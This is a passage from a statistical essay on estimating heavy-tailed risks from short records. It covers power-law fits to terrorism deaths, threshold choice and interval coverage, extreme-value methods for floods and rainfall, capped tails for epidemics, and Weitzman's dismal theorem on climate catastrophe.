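Even with the corrected numbers, the average for terrorism is hard to estimate. With a = 1.4, the average of roughly 1,000 attacks is only as accurate as the average of 30 normally distributed observations. Clauset and Woodard's database contained 994 attacks above the threshold worldwide over 40 years, and a single country would have far fewer.

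### Small errors in the exponent

An analyst who distrusts the observed average can estimate the tail exponent and calculate the mean from it. This uses the data more efficiently because the estimate depends on the logarithms of the event sizes, so one huge event has much less influence. But with n events, the standard error of an estimated exponent a is still about a/√n, and a small percentage error in the estimated probability of losses near the threshold becomes a very large one for extreme losses.

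With 50 attacks and a = 1.4, the standard error is 0.2, and the usual 95% range runs from 1.0 to 1.8. One attack in 275 kills more people than the New York attack did if a is 1.0, compared with one in about 25,000 if a is 1.8. The chance that an attack kills more than a million people is 1 in 100,000 if a is 1.0 and 1 in a billion if a is 1.8.

| Attacks above the threshold | 95% range for a | Average toll | Variation in the chance of more than 2,749 deaths | Variation in the chance of more than a million |
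|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 23 to infinite | 90-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 200 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 27 to 60 | 9-fold | 100-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 30 to 43 | 3-fold | 10-fold |

Fifty attacks are therefore too few to establish or refute premise 3, that the expected loss is enormous or infinite. A thousand would be enough to determine whether the mean is finite, but only if the power law continues without limit. The probability of an attack that kills a million people would still be uncertain by a factor of ten.

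### Choosing the threshold and the curve

The table's figures are optimistic because they hold only if the analyst already knows the threshold and the type of curve. In practice, the analyst has to choose both from the same few events.

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold. They warn that the choice greatly affects the results and that analysts often ignore this uncertainty once they have chosen. They illustrate the problem with summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. When they estimated the tail with a formula designed for power laws, the 100-year rainfall rose steadily as they lowered the threshold. When they fitted a GPD, the shape parameter changed considerably but the 100-year rainfall stayed about the same. That stability is reassuring for a return period shorter than the record,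 but much less so for events far beyond it, where the shape parameter matters most.

A poor threshold can even make a thin tail look as if it had an infinite mean. If attacks followed the exponential distribution with a threshold of 10 and an average of 35, but an analyst fitted a power law by maximum likelihood, the estimate of *a* from a long record would be about 0.95, which implies an infinite mean. With the threshold raised to 35, the estimate would be 2.1, and at 60 it would be 3.2. This steady rise would reveal the mistake in a record of thousands of events, as would a goodness-of-fit test, but both checks can fail when there are only a few dozen events.

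Choosing the threshold automatically removes the analyst's discretion but can still produce errors. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) studied the method that Clauset and colleagues applied to terrorism, which picks the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the data above it and the fitted power law. They simulated records that followed a power law exactly from the smallest event upwards, so the best choice was to keep every event. In long records, the method discarded more than a quarter of the events about 25% of the time and more than half about 8% of the time. Discarding events made the typical error in the estimated exponent 33% larger for records of 100 events and 37% larger for records of 10,000.

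The threshold also affected estimates of *a* in the terrorism data. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, *a* averaged 1.21 across resampled records with a threshold of 4 or 5 deaths and 1.40 across those with a threshold of 9 or 10. One published response to that paper questioned whether the data contained 853 events comparable to 11 September. It recommended a higher threshold as the cautious choice because this would reduce bias, though it would increase random error.

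Even if analysts agree on the threshold and the exponent, the shape they assume for the far tail can change the estimated average toll about tenfold. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, uses data on 72 historical epidemics. A power law fitted to those with more than 200,000 deaths has an exponent of a = 0.62, so its mean is infinite. No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the tail has to bend or stop somewhere. Corral kept the exponent the same and compared several ways of limiting the tail, which gave average tolls from 2.7 million to 30 million for epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths.

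The observed average of 14 million could be five times too high or less than half the true figure, and the record contains too few very large epidemics to show which. Corral concludes that the main difficulty is this lack of data from the far tail, rather than the infinite mean of the power law. Even a model with a finite mean gives an unreliable answer if the mean depends on a part of the distribution that the data don't cover.

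### Intervals that are too narrow

Researchers usually report a confidence interval to show how uncertain an estimate is. A 90% interval should contain the true value in nine out of ten repetitions of the study. Heavy-tailed data can make the intervals too narrow, so readers underestimate the uncertainty.

Cui and colleagues tested the resampling method that Clauset and Woodard had used for their 90% intervals. They generated artificial attacks from three distributions:

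- a pure power law with a = 1.4 and a threshold of 10
- a mixture of small attacks drawn from the real database and larger ones drawn from that power law
- a GPD with the same tail exponent, which approaches a power law only gradually

They tested each distribution both with the threshold fixed at 10 and with a threshold chosen by the program, which made six set-ups. In each set-up, they simulated 1,000 records of 1,000 attacks and checked how often the interval contained the true probability of at least one attack as large as the one in New York.

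The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. In four set-ups they came very close to 90%, but they contained it only 64% of the time for the mixture with a fixed threshold and 71% of the time for the GPD with a threshold chosen by the program.

The failures had different causes. In the mixture, only about 75 of each record's 1,000 attacks lay above the threshold, and Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing the threshold hid some of the uncertainty about the tail. The median interval was only 3 percentage points wide, compared with 10 when the program chose the threshold. With the GPD, the program tended to choose too low a threshold and estimate too heavy a tail.

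The usual confidence interval for the exponent is similarly unreliable when the automatic method chooses the threshold. Drees and colleagues found that the nominal 95% interval then misses the true exponent more than 8% of the time, and the 99% interval more than 2% of the time, even if the data follow a perfect power law. They derived a wider interval that corrects the problem in that case, but real data rarely follow a power law so exactly.

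### Records that look too heavy or too light

Two records from the same distribution can lead to opposite conclusions about its tail. Among records of 100 attacks drawn from the power law with a = 1.4, about one in twenty contains no attack with more than 120 deaths, which is close to the typical largest toll under the exponential. Another one in twenty contains an attack with more than 2,200 deaths.

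In *Undersampling power-law size distributions*, Geist and Parsons (2014) drew artificial hazard catalogs from a pure power law. Some catalogs contained one or more events that looked too large for the curve, while others seemed to run out of large events too early. The apparent shortage is harder to recognize as an accident of sampling because natural hazards have physical limits, so we expect the tail to end somewhere.

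They also fitted tapered power laws to real catalogs of tsunamis, floods and earthquakes. They could estimate the size above which the tail falls off faster than a pure power law, but the estimate often changed as the catalog grew. They could not put an upper bound on that size, so they could never rule out a pure power law.

A quiet record is some evidence that a hazard has a thin tail, but often not much, so people who cite one as proof that the hazard is minor are claiming too much. The largest of 100 attacks is about seven times as likely to kill no more than 125 people under the exponential as under the power law. Someone who had thought the two equally likely, and knew only that the largest toll was no more than 125, should still give the power law about one chance in eight. Under the power law, an attack with more than 1,000 deaths remains a serious possibility.

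Small samples are also a problem for people who use a fitted curve to justify unlimited prevention. If 50 events give an estimate of a = 0.95 for the tail exponent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.2, so the mean loss could be finite or infinite. One enormous event can rule out a particular thin-tailed curve, but it cannot show that the tail continues unchanged to losses a hundred times larger. Geist and Parsons prefer to estimate probabilities with the help of independent physical knowledge, such as limits on the size of a hazard's source, rather than plan for a fixed worst case taken from the historical record.

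## How extreme-value statistics handles short records

Extreme-value statistics gives analysts a reason to prefer certain curves before they look at the data. It also offers several ways to add information that a short record lacks, each of which relies on its own assumption.

### Two limit theorems

Averages of many independent values from one distribution tend to follow a bell curve, as long as the distribution's variance is finite. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem gives a similar result for maxima. Suppose the largest of n independent values from one distribution is rescaled by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, where both constants may depend on n. If the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as n grows, and the limit is not a single number, then the limit must be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution.

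Under the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a GPD as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) explains that the two theorems require the same condition. If a distribution's maxima converge to a GEV, its excesses converge to a GPD with the same shape parameter, xi.

The condition concerns the far tail, and most continuous distributions used for hazards satisfy it. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, sort the common ones by the xi they produce. Power-law tails give a positive xi. The normal, lognormal and gamma distributions give an xi of zero, and distributions with an upper limit generally give a negative one. The values need not be fully independent, but extreme values far apart in time must not depend on each other.

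The theorems justify the form of the fitted tail but allow any value of xi, so they are compatible with both a flood that has an upper limit and a loss with an infinite mean. If losses have an upper limit, the ultimate xi cannot be positive, even if a power law fits well far below that limit.

The theorems also do not guarantee that the distribution of the largest value in one year is close to the limit. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), Fisher and Tippett noticed that convergence is extremely slow for the normal distribution and recommended an intermediate approximation instead of the final one. Convergence is just as slow for the lognormal. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, xi is zero in the limit, but the GEV that best matches the tail around the typical largest of 365 values has an xi of about 0.23. For the largest of ten million values, xi is still about 0.15.

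Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis use rainfall to demonstrate the problem. They took two curves that both describe rainfall on wet days well, one with a power-law tail and one with a lighter tail. They calculated the exact distribution of the largest of 87 wet days, the number in a typical year. For the power law, the matching GEV had an xi of 0.19, close to the true 0.18. For the lighter tail, it had an xi of 0.10, although the limiting value for the maxima is zero. In that case the Gumbel distribution, the theoretically correct limit, severely underestimated rare rainfall, while the GEV overestimated it. A positive xi can therefore be a sensible choice for a 100-year estimate without being evidence that the tail is a power law.

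### How record length changes the estimated shape

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also fitted a GEV to yearly maximum daily rainfall at 15,137 stations worldwide, with records of 40 to 163 years. The average xi was 0.077 for records of 40 to 50 years and 0.116 for those of at least 121 years. The share of stations with a positive xi rose from 71.8% to 91.0%.

To separate the effect of length from differences between stations, they cut 5,049 of the longer records into pieces of 10 to 115 years and fitted each piece. The average and the spread of the estimates followed smooth curves:

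| Length of record | Average estimated xi | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 50 years | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100 years | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Limit for very long records | 0.114 | 0.045 |

Short records make tails look slightly too light on average, but the variation between estimates is a much bigger problem. With ten years of data, two stations with identical tails could easily give shape parameter estimates of −0.2 and 0.3, the first implying an upper limit and the second a very heavy tail.

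They use these curves to correct individual estimates. They calculate how far an estimate lies above or below the average for its record length, shrink that difference, and add it to 0.114, the average for long records. A 50-year record with an estimated xi of −0.05 would get a corrected value of about 0.06. This assumes that the station's true xi comes from the same bell curve as the other stations'. Even the long-record average implies a tail exponent of nearly 9, well above the 2 needed for daily rainfall to have a finite mean and variance.

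Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014), in *Rainfall extremes*, repeated the exercise with the GPD and obtained somewhat lighter tails, with long-record averages of xi between 0.061 and 0.097 depending on the season. They used 1,898 records from 1970 to 2011, and the GPD passed goodness-of-fit tests at the expected rate only when they kept about two events per season each year. Lower thresholds gave steadier estimates of xi and heavier apparent tails, partly because they let ordinary rain into the sample.

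They also suggest that tails look heavy because the climate fluctuates. Suppose storm sizes follow an exponential distribution within each year, but their mean varies from year to year. If the reciprocal of that mean follows a gamma distribution, storm sizes pooled across all years follow exactly a GPD with a positive xi. The long-run distribution then has a heavy tail, even though no single year's distribution does.

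### Borrowing from other sites

Regional frequency analysis pools records from similar rivers. Analysts usually divide each river's floods by its average flood, fit one curve to all the ratios, and multiply the curve by a river's average flood to estimate its flows. Pooling provides many more floods for estimating xi, but it assumes that the rivers differ only in scale. That assumption would be hard to defend for terrorism, where the fitted exponents differed between rich countries and the rest.

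Pooled gauges also provide less information than the same number of independent gauges would, because one storm can flood several rivers. If the errors in ten rivers' estimates of xi have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the average of those estimates is only as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent ones. Pooling doesn't extend the records back in time either, so ten gauges installed in 1946 provide no data on a flood in 1804.

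A prior distribution is another way to bring in regional experience. The hydrologists Martins and Stedinger proposed one in 2000 to prevent the absurd values of xi that maximum likelihood can give in small samples. Their prior has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.122. If a record gives an estimate of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.12, the prior and the data carry almost equal weight, and the combined estimate is about 0.23, which raises the tail exponent from 2.9 to 4.4.

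This prior is reasonable for a river similar to those it was based on, but it would pull the estimate for an exceptional river towards values typical of ordinary ones. Its upper limit of 0.5 for xi also guarantees a finite variance, so the result is not evidence that the variance is finite.

### Old floods as censored data

Historical evidence rarely gives a flow for every year. A chronicle might record only that a flood covered a bridge, and the lack of entries for other years suggests that the water stayed lower. Statisticians call such data censored because they know only that each value lies above or below some level.

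The American guideline, USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (Bulletin 17C), sets out a standard way to use this evidence. Analysts enter each year's flood as a range, which can be narrow for a gauged year and very wide for an ungauged one. For each period they also state a perception threshold, the smallest flood that would have left a record. The expected moments algorithm then fits a log-Pearson III distribution. It uses a trial curve to estimate what the unmeasured floods contribute to the mean, variance and skew, refits the curve, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. *Comparisons of two moments‐based estimators that utilize historical and paleoflood data* (2003) used simulations to compare the algorithm with the previous guideline's weighting procedure, and found that the algorithm could make effective use of four types of historical evidence.

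One of the guideline's examples, on the Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, combines 85 yearly peaks with evidence going back to 1165. The guideline also takes a weighted average of the skew from the local record and a regional value, and includes a test to keep unusually small floods from distorting the fitted curve.

Historical evidence can change an estimate based on a short gauge record, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a gauge measured 50 floods above 100 m³/s in 50 years, the largest about 270 m³/s, and that a power law with a = 4 fits them best. A flood above 500 m³/s should then occur on average once in 5^4, or 625, years. Suppose also that local records show two floods above 500 m³/s in the 200 years before the gauge.

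The maximum-likelihood estimate of a is the one with the highest log-likelihood, the logarithm of the evidence's probability. If we treat the rate of one flood a year above 100 m³/s as known, the gauge contributes

50 ln a − 12.5a

where 12.5 is the sum of the logarithms of the measured floods relative to 100 m³/s. The earlier 200 years contribute

−2a ln 5 − 200 × 5^(−a)

The first term represents the two large floods. The second is minus the number of such floods expected in 200 years, so it counts against any value of *a* that predicts too many.

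| Evidence | Best a | Return period of a flood above 500 m³/s (95% interval) | 1,000-year flood (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge only | 4.0 | 625 years (120–4,400) | 560 m³/s (380–1,010) |
| Gauge, and no flood above 500 m³/s in 200 earlier years | 4.1 | 780 years (180–5,000) | 530 m³/s (370–850) |
| Gauge, and two such floods in 200 earlier years | 3.5 | 260 years (84–1,080) | 740 m³/s (490–1,230) |

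Two old floods cut the estimated return period by more than half. Finding no old floods would have changed the estimate much less, since the gauge record already implied only 0.3 such floods in 200 years. The other 198 years also affect the estimate. An analyst who added the two floods but ignored those years would get a return period of about 170 years instead of 260.

The calculation assumes that people would have recorded every flood above 500 m³/s. If they missed two, making the true number four, the estimate would fall to about 130 years. The calculation also assumes that a given water level meant the same flow before later changes to the channel as after them. The 200 years must begin when reliable records begin, because starting with the first known flood would exaggerate the frequency, much as choosing a start date just before 11 September 2001 does for terrorism.

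Including historical floods in the Ahr record raised the estimate of xi from 0.06 to 0.26. Kidson and Richards (2005), in *Flood frequency analysis*, consider historical evidence the best available test of competing flood-frequency curves, even if it covers only about a century.

### Plots, intervals and rival models

Graphs can reveal that an assumption is wrong, although they add no information to the data. In a threshold-stability plot, the analyst fits a GPD above each of a series of rising thresholds and plots xi against the threshold. Once the threshold is high enough for the GPD to be a good approximation, the estimates should stay level apart from random variation. That variation grows as fewer observations exceed the threshold, so the estimates are noisiest at the highest thresholds, where the theorem's conditions are most nearly met.

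A Hill plot does the same for a power law. Hill's estimator of xi is one divided by the maximum-likelihood estimate of a, with the threshold set at the (k+1)th largest value. The plot shows the estimate of xi for each k, and a level stretch suggests a stable exponent. But the estimator always gives a positive xi, even for exponential data, and a short level stretch can appear by chance.

Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* that Hill's estimator approaches the true value only if the analyst changes k, the number of largest values used, appropriately as the sample grows. Their alternative uses values above a fixed fraction of the record so far and works for any choice of that fraction. In simulations it was about as accurate as Hill's estimator and needed far fewer full measurements. The method mainly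 helps when measurements are expensive, as in tests that destroy the object, and it cannot provide data on extreme events that have not happened.

Wang, Merz and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring heavy tails of flood distributions through hydrograph recession analysis*, use ordinary daily flows to infer whether a river's floods are heavy-tailed. They measure how quickly the river falls after a peak. In their model, the rate of fall is proportional to the flow raised to some power, and flows have a power-law tail if that power exceeds 2. In tests across Germany, the method identified heavy-tailed rivers reliably, even from short records. It uses thousands of daily flows, but assumes that the largest floods drain through the catchment in the same way as smaller ones.

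Statisticians often prefer a profile-likelihood interval for showing the uncertainty in a return level, such as the 100-year flood. They try each possible return level and adjust the curve's other parameters to fit the data as well as possible. They keep every level whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the best, which gives a 95% interval in large samples. The intervals in the table come from this rule, though the example has only one parameter to vary. For the gauge record alone, the 1,000-year flood is 560 m³/s, with an interval from 380 to 1,010. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give 290 to 830, which is too low at both ends. The profile interval is lopsided because the data rule out very small values more firmly than very large ones, but it still assumes that the chosen type of curve is right.

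Where different kinds of storm cause floods, as they may on the Ahr, analysts can fit a separate curve to each kind of flood and combine the curves. If the kinds are independent, the chance that the year's largest flood stays below x is the product of the chances that the largest flood of each kind does. This method uses knowledge of what caused each flood, but it has more parameters to estimate. Kidson and Richards describe Canadian studies that identified west-coast floods from winter rain as a separate group.

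Kidson and Richards also recommend comparing several models, because nobody can test a curve's predictions far beyond the record within a human lifetime. Different goodness-of-fit tests can favor different curves for the same data. National standards also differ: American agencies have used log-Pearson III since 1967, while Britain switched from an extreme-value distribution to the generalized logistic in 1999. Neither current standard is one of the limit distributions. Reporting several results side by side, as Clauset and Woodard did for terrorism, shows how much the answer depends on the curve. But the range of results is not a confidence interval, since all the curves could be wrong in the same direction.

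### Predicting 100-year levels from ten-year windows

Sandbichler and Hell (2026), in *The data-driven extreme value distribution*, tested how well ten years of Alpine rainfall data can predict a 100-year level. They used the heaviest five-minute rainfall on each wet day at six Austrian stations with at least 25 years of data. From these records they took 192 overlapping ten-year windows, estimated the 100-year level from each, and compared it with a reference value from the station's full record.

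A GEV fitted to yearly maxima uses only ten values from each ten-year window. The study's own method, DDEVD, uses every wet day, about 70 a year. It smooths each year's values into a continuous distribution, raises the cumulative probability to the power of the number of wet days to get the distribution of that year's maximum, and averages the results over the ten years. MEV, an older method also tested, does much the same but assumes that wet-day rainfall follows a Weibull distribution.

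| Method | Median estimate, compared with the reference | Middle half of the windows |
|---|---|---|
| DDEVD | 4% too low | from 12% too low to 23% too high |
| GEV | 8% too low | from 24% too low to 30% too high |
| MEV | 48% too low | from 55% too low to 39% too low |

The GEV estimate was wrong by more than 50% in about one window in five, while the DDEVD estimate was that far off in fewer than one in fifty. The MEV results show that a wrong assumption about the curve can cause large errors even with plenty of data. For daily rainfall totals, where the Weibull curve fits well, all three methods did reasonably well, with median estimates between 8% too low and 13% too high.

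The test is weaker than these figures suggest, because nobody knows the true 100-year levels. The paper gives the longest records as 33 years, although 192 windows from six stations would require about 41. The formula behind the reference values assigns the largest yearly maximum a return period of about 55 years in a 33-year record and 69 years in a 41-year record. The reference must therefore be either an extrapolation or close to the largest value seen. A method that stays close to the observed data will naturally agree with it, while the GEV, which extrapolates more freely, can look worse than it is. The windows also come from the same records as the reference, so the two are not independent.

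DDEVD also makes an assumption about the far tail. For the five-minute data, it smooths the logarithms of rainfall with bell curves, which gives it a lognormal tail beyond the largest observation rather than a power-law tail. Sandbichler and Hell acknowledge that it converges slowly in the far tail and advise caution when xi is very large. Their results support using all the wet days to estimate moderately rare rainfall, but they don't show that ten years of data are enough to estimate the shape of a tail. It would have been fairer to compare DDEVD with a GEV that used a regional estimate or a prior for xi.

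### When old data describe a different climate

The main objection to using long records is that the risk may have changed. Flood-frequency analysis normally assumes stationarity, which *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* defines as statistical properties, such as the mean, variance and skew, staying the same over time. Changes in climate and land use can alter these properties gradually or abruptly. Marti, Ryberg and Levin (2023), in *Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest*, warn that ignoring such changes may misrepresent the risk, and note that Bulletin 17C gives no guidance on allowing for them. Sandbichler and Hell argue that, for very short bursts of rain, the climate may stay effectively constant for less than a decade. If so, a flood from 200 years ago could be a misleading guide to today's risk.

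One reply is to model the change, for example by letting the GEV's location and scale depend on time or temperature. This uses the old data without treating past and present as identical. But it requires estimating more parameters from a record that could barely support three, and a trend fitted to 50 years may not continue. Many analysts therefore keep the shape parameter xi constant, on the assumption that warming makes floods larger without changing the shape of the tail.

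Long records are also needed to recognize change. British historical records contain several earlier periods with as many large floods as recent decades, so an analyst with only a short record could mistake a temporary cluster for a trend. When Serinaldi and Kilsby tested for steady trends in extreme daily rainfall from 1970 to 2011, they found them in about 5% of records in spring and summer, which is what chance alone would produce, and in at most 7–8% in autumn and winter. These results are weak evidence of stability, because 42 years is a short time for detecting a change in rare events.

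Discarding old data can also cause large errors. In the rainfall study, estimates of xi from ten-year records varied three times as much as those from 100-year records. In the river example, suppose that warming has made every flood 20% larger. With a = 3.5, a flood above 500 m³/s becomes 1.9 times as frequent, so its return period falls from about 260 years to 140. Discarding the two historical floods would instead raise the estimate to 625 years. Keeping them and adjusting their sizes to the present climate would be better. Adjustment works less well if warming changes the type of flood, for instance by replacing snowmelt floods with floods from summer storms, because the old floods then have no modern equivalent.

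## When the fitted tail gives an infinite expected loss

The main power law fitted to terrorism has a finite mean, but a fit to part of the same data has an infinite one. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* includes a separate fit to attacks from 1968 to 1997, when the database covered mainly international attacks, in which the attackers and the target came from different countries. The power law fitted to the roughly 1,600 deadly attacks in this period starts at one death and has alpha = 1.93, with a standard error of 0.04, so a = 0.93. If that power law continues without limit, as premise 2 requires, the expected number of deaths per attack is infinite, and premise 3 follows.

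The data are too weak to establish that the expected loss is infinite. A tail exponent two standard errors higher would be 1.01, which gives a finite mean. The estimate also depends mostly on small attacks, since under the fitted curve 58% of deadly attacks kill exactly one person. The fit looks doubtful for large attacks, because the curve implies about three with more than 500 deaths in this part of the record, which contains none. A shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so the tail may start to fall faster than the curve at a few hundred deaths.

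### What a cap does

No attack can kill more people than are alive, so a power law for deaths must end somewhere. If it stops abruptly at a largest possible toll H, and its threshold is one death, the mean is very nearly

mean = [a/(1 − a)] × (H^(1 − a) − 1)

for any a other than 1. With a = 0.93 this is 13.3 × (H^0.07 − 1). The outer columns of the table use exponents two standard errors either side of the estimate:

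| Largest possible attack | Average deaths, a = 0.85 | a = 0.93 | a = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 deaths | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 million deaths | 47 | 24 | 14 |
| 8 billion deaths | 168 | 52 | 21 |
| No limit | infinite | infinite | 101 |

Even a cap at the world's population reduces the mean from infinity to 52 deaths, because each doubling in size adds only 5% more to the mean than the one before. It takes only 33 doublings to go from one death to 8 billion.

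There were about 53 of these attacks a year, so an average of 52 deaths per attack would mean about 2,800 expected deaths a year. This figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Attacks that kill more than a million people account for 59% of those deaths, and at this rate one would occur about every 7,000 years. We can't use a 30-year record to check whether the curve is right at that size. The formula also treats deaths as a continuous quantity. Counting them in whole numbers, as the original fit does, would lower every finite figure in the table by a third to two-fifths.

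With a cap of 8 billion, it matters much less whether the fitted exponent is just below 1 or just above it. Without the cap, the mean is infinite for the lower exponent and 101 for the higher one. With it, the means are 52 and 21, so the uncapped mean of 101 was almost five times too high. Conte and Kelly therefore take an infinite moment in a fit as a sign that the data contain few or no observations near the physical limit.

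A physical limit always makes the expected loss finite, but the result is modest here only because a is close to 1. The capped mean grows roughly as H^(1 − a), so if a were 0.5, a cap of 8 billion would leave an average of about 89,000 deaths per attack. A cap therefore doesn't always rule out the version of premise 3 in which the expected loss is enormous but finite, and that version has to be checked case by case.

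### Tapers and the shadow mean

A power law can also be tapered instead of stopped abruptly, by multiplying the density by exp(−x/theta), where theta is a large size. When a is below 1, the tapered mean grows roughly as theta^(1 − a), much as the capped mean grows with H.

The position of the taper can matter more than its form. In Corral's comparison of models for large epidemics, an abrupt stop at 8 billion deaths gives an average toll of 18.3 million, while a taper with theta at 1% of the world's population gives 2.7 million. Corral considers the whole population a poor upper bound, because the largest outbreaks need not grow in proportion to it. In one simple model, infection spreads along a branching tree. When each case causes one new case on average, the largest outbreaks grow with the square of the number of generations, while the population grows exponentially.

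Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb proposed another way to handle a bounded loss that looks as if it had an infinite mean. As Corral describes their method, they convert each toll x into an unbounded "dual" value z:

z = L − (H − L) × ln[(H − x)/(H − L)]

Here L is the smallest toll in the data and H is the world's population. For tolls far below H, z is almost equal to x. With H at 8 billion, an epidemic that kills 100 million has a dual value z of about 100.6 million. As x approaches H, z grows without limit. Cirillo and Taleb fit a heavy tail to z, convert the fitted distribution back to x, and calculate the mean, which they call the "shadow mean". This mean is finite because no toll can exceed H, and it accounts for possible catastrophes larger than any on record.

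Corral objects that nothing about epidemics justifies this conversion. A power law without a limit gives some probability to impossible tolls above 8 billion. The conversion squeezes that probability into the range just below H, whereas an abrupt cap would discard it and rescale the rest. For example, a dual value of 80 billion becomes an epidemic that kills all but about 360,000 people. The probability density climbs without limit as the toll approaches the whole population, although Cirillo and Taleb presented their method as a smooth truncation.

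For epidemics that pass 200,000 deaths, the conversion gives a shadow mean of 26.5 million deaths, compared with a mean of 18.3 million for the abrupt stop. Under the conversion, about one such epidemic in 700 kills more than 5 billion people, and those epidemics account for almost 40% of the shadow mean.

The criticism of the conversion is sound, but it does not give us a better estimate, because the abrupt stop is just as arbitrary. The two methods begin to differ at a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a record of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of containing one larger than that.

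### Infinite means in bank-loss models

Capping the tail assumes that the fitted exponent holds all the way up to the cap, but an infinite mean may be a sign that the model is wrong. Banks got infinite means when they fitted extreme-value distributions to operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Their estimates of xi were above 1, so the exponent a was below 1.

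Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin warned in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (2006) against using such fits mechanically. Contaminated data or a mixture of different kinds of loss can make the mean appear infinite. An unsuitable threshold can do the same, as in the exponential example with an estimated exponent of 0.95.

They also pointed out how an infinite mean affects reserves. Suppose a bank must hold enough capital to cover a loss exceeded only once in 1,000 years, and it has two independent business lines with the same power-law tail. The capital for both together is then about 2^(1/a) times the capital for one. With a = 1.4, that is 1.6 times, so combining the lines saves money compared with holding two separate reserves. With a = 0.93, it is 2.1 times, so combining them appears to make the bank less safe. A regulator who accepted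 the fit would have to conclude that diversification is harmful, based on losses far larger than any in the data.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

People can't lose more money or consumption than they have, but the harm from losing it may be unlimited. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how ordinary statistical uncertainty about a bounded loss can lead to an unlimited willingness to pay. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

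The model compares the present with a date about two centuries away. Consumption per person is 1 today and C at the later date, after subtracting any damage from climate change. Economists commonly measure the benefit of consumption by the utility function

U(C) = C^(1 − eta)/(1 − eta)

where eta, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, says how strongly people dislike risk. If eta is 2, utility is −1/C. Falling from 1 to 0.5 then costs one unit of utility, and falling from 0.01 to 0.005 costs 100. As C approaches zero, utility falls without limit. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−eta), which rises without limit.

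How much should people give up today to provide one small, certain unit of consumption later? Apart from a discount for time, the answer is the average of C^(−eta) over all possible futures. Suppose that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean mu and a known standard deviation s. That average is

exp(−eta × mu + eta² × s²/2)

which is finite. It does rise very quickly with s, however. With eta = 2 and mu = 0, it is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and 66 million when s is 3.

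In practice nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations, n, which in the climate example loosely represent scientific and economic studies. Weitzman uses Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior (a weight for each possible s before seeing the data) and updates it with the observations. His prior is proportional to s^(−k), a standard choice for someone with no information about the scale. After n observations, the weight on large values of s falls as s increases, in proportion to s^(−(n + k)).

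Averaging the normal curves with these weights produces a Student's t distribution for the logarithm of consumption. It resembles a normal distribution near the center, but its density falls as a power law in the tails. More observations make the tails fall faster, but they still follow a power law. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the same thing happens with many other starting distributions whose scale is unknown.

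The willingness to pay for a certain unit of future consumption is the unit's value at each s, averaged using the weight on s. The value grows as exp(eta² × s²/2), while the weight shrinks only as s^(−(n + k)). The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite for every finite n. On this reasoning, people should give up any amount short of everything for the first small, certain unit.

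This expected loss can be infinite even when the tail exponent is much higher than those that make expected deaths infinite. With 50 observations and k = 1, the t distribution has a tail exponent of 50, which makes its tail far lighter than that of any flood or terrorism record. The average still diverges because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. If eta is 2, mu is 0 and the observed spread is moderate, the contribution from more extreme outcomes starts to grow only when C falls below about one hundred-billionth of today's level. For someone who consumes $10,000 a year, that is far less than a cent a year, so the infinity comes from levels of consumption on which nobody could live.

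Weitzman recognizes this and sets a minimum level of consumption, or floor, that represents death. The floor depends on lambda, which is like the value of a statistical life but for civilization as a whole. The higher the value placed on avoiding catastrophe, the lower the floor. With eta = 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption if lambda is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if lambda is 1,000 times. The theorem is about what happens as lambda grows without limit.

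Willingness to pay is finite for any fixed floor, but it can depend heavily on where the floor is. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. If lambda is 1,000 and eta is 2, people should pay up to 83% of their consumption to avoid it. If lambda is 100 instead, the figure is 33%. He thinks we know very little about lambda, so the theorem is better understood as a warning about sensitivity than as proof that anything is infinitely valuable.

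### Is the tail really that heavy?

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the modeling of climate policy, disputes both the tail and the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objects that scientists can draw on physics and evidence from the distant past as well as samples from an unknown distribution. He uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C, and concludes that the tail should stop there.

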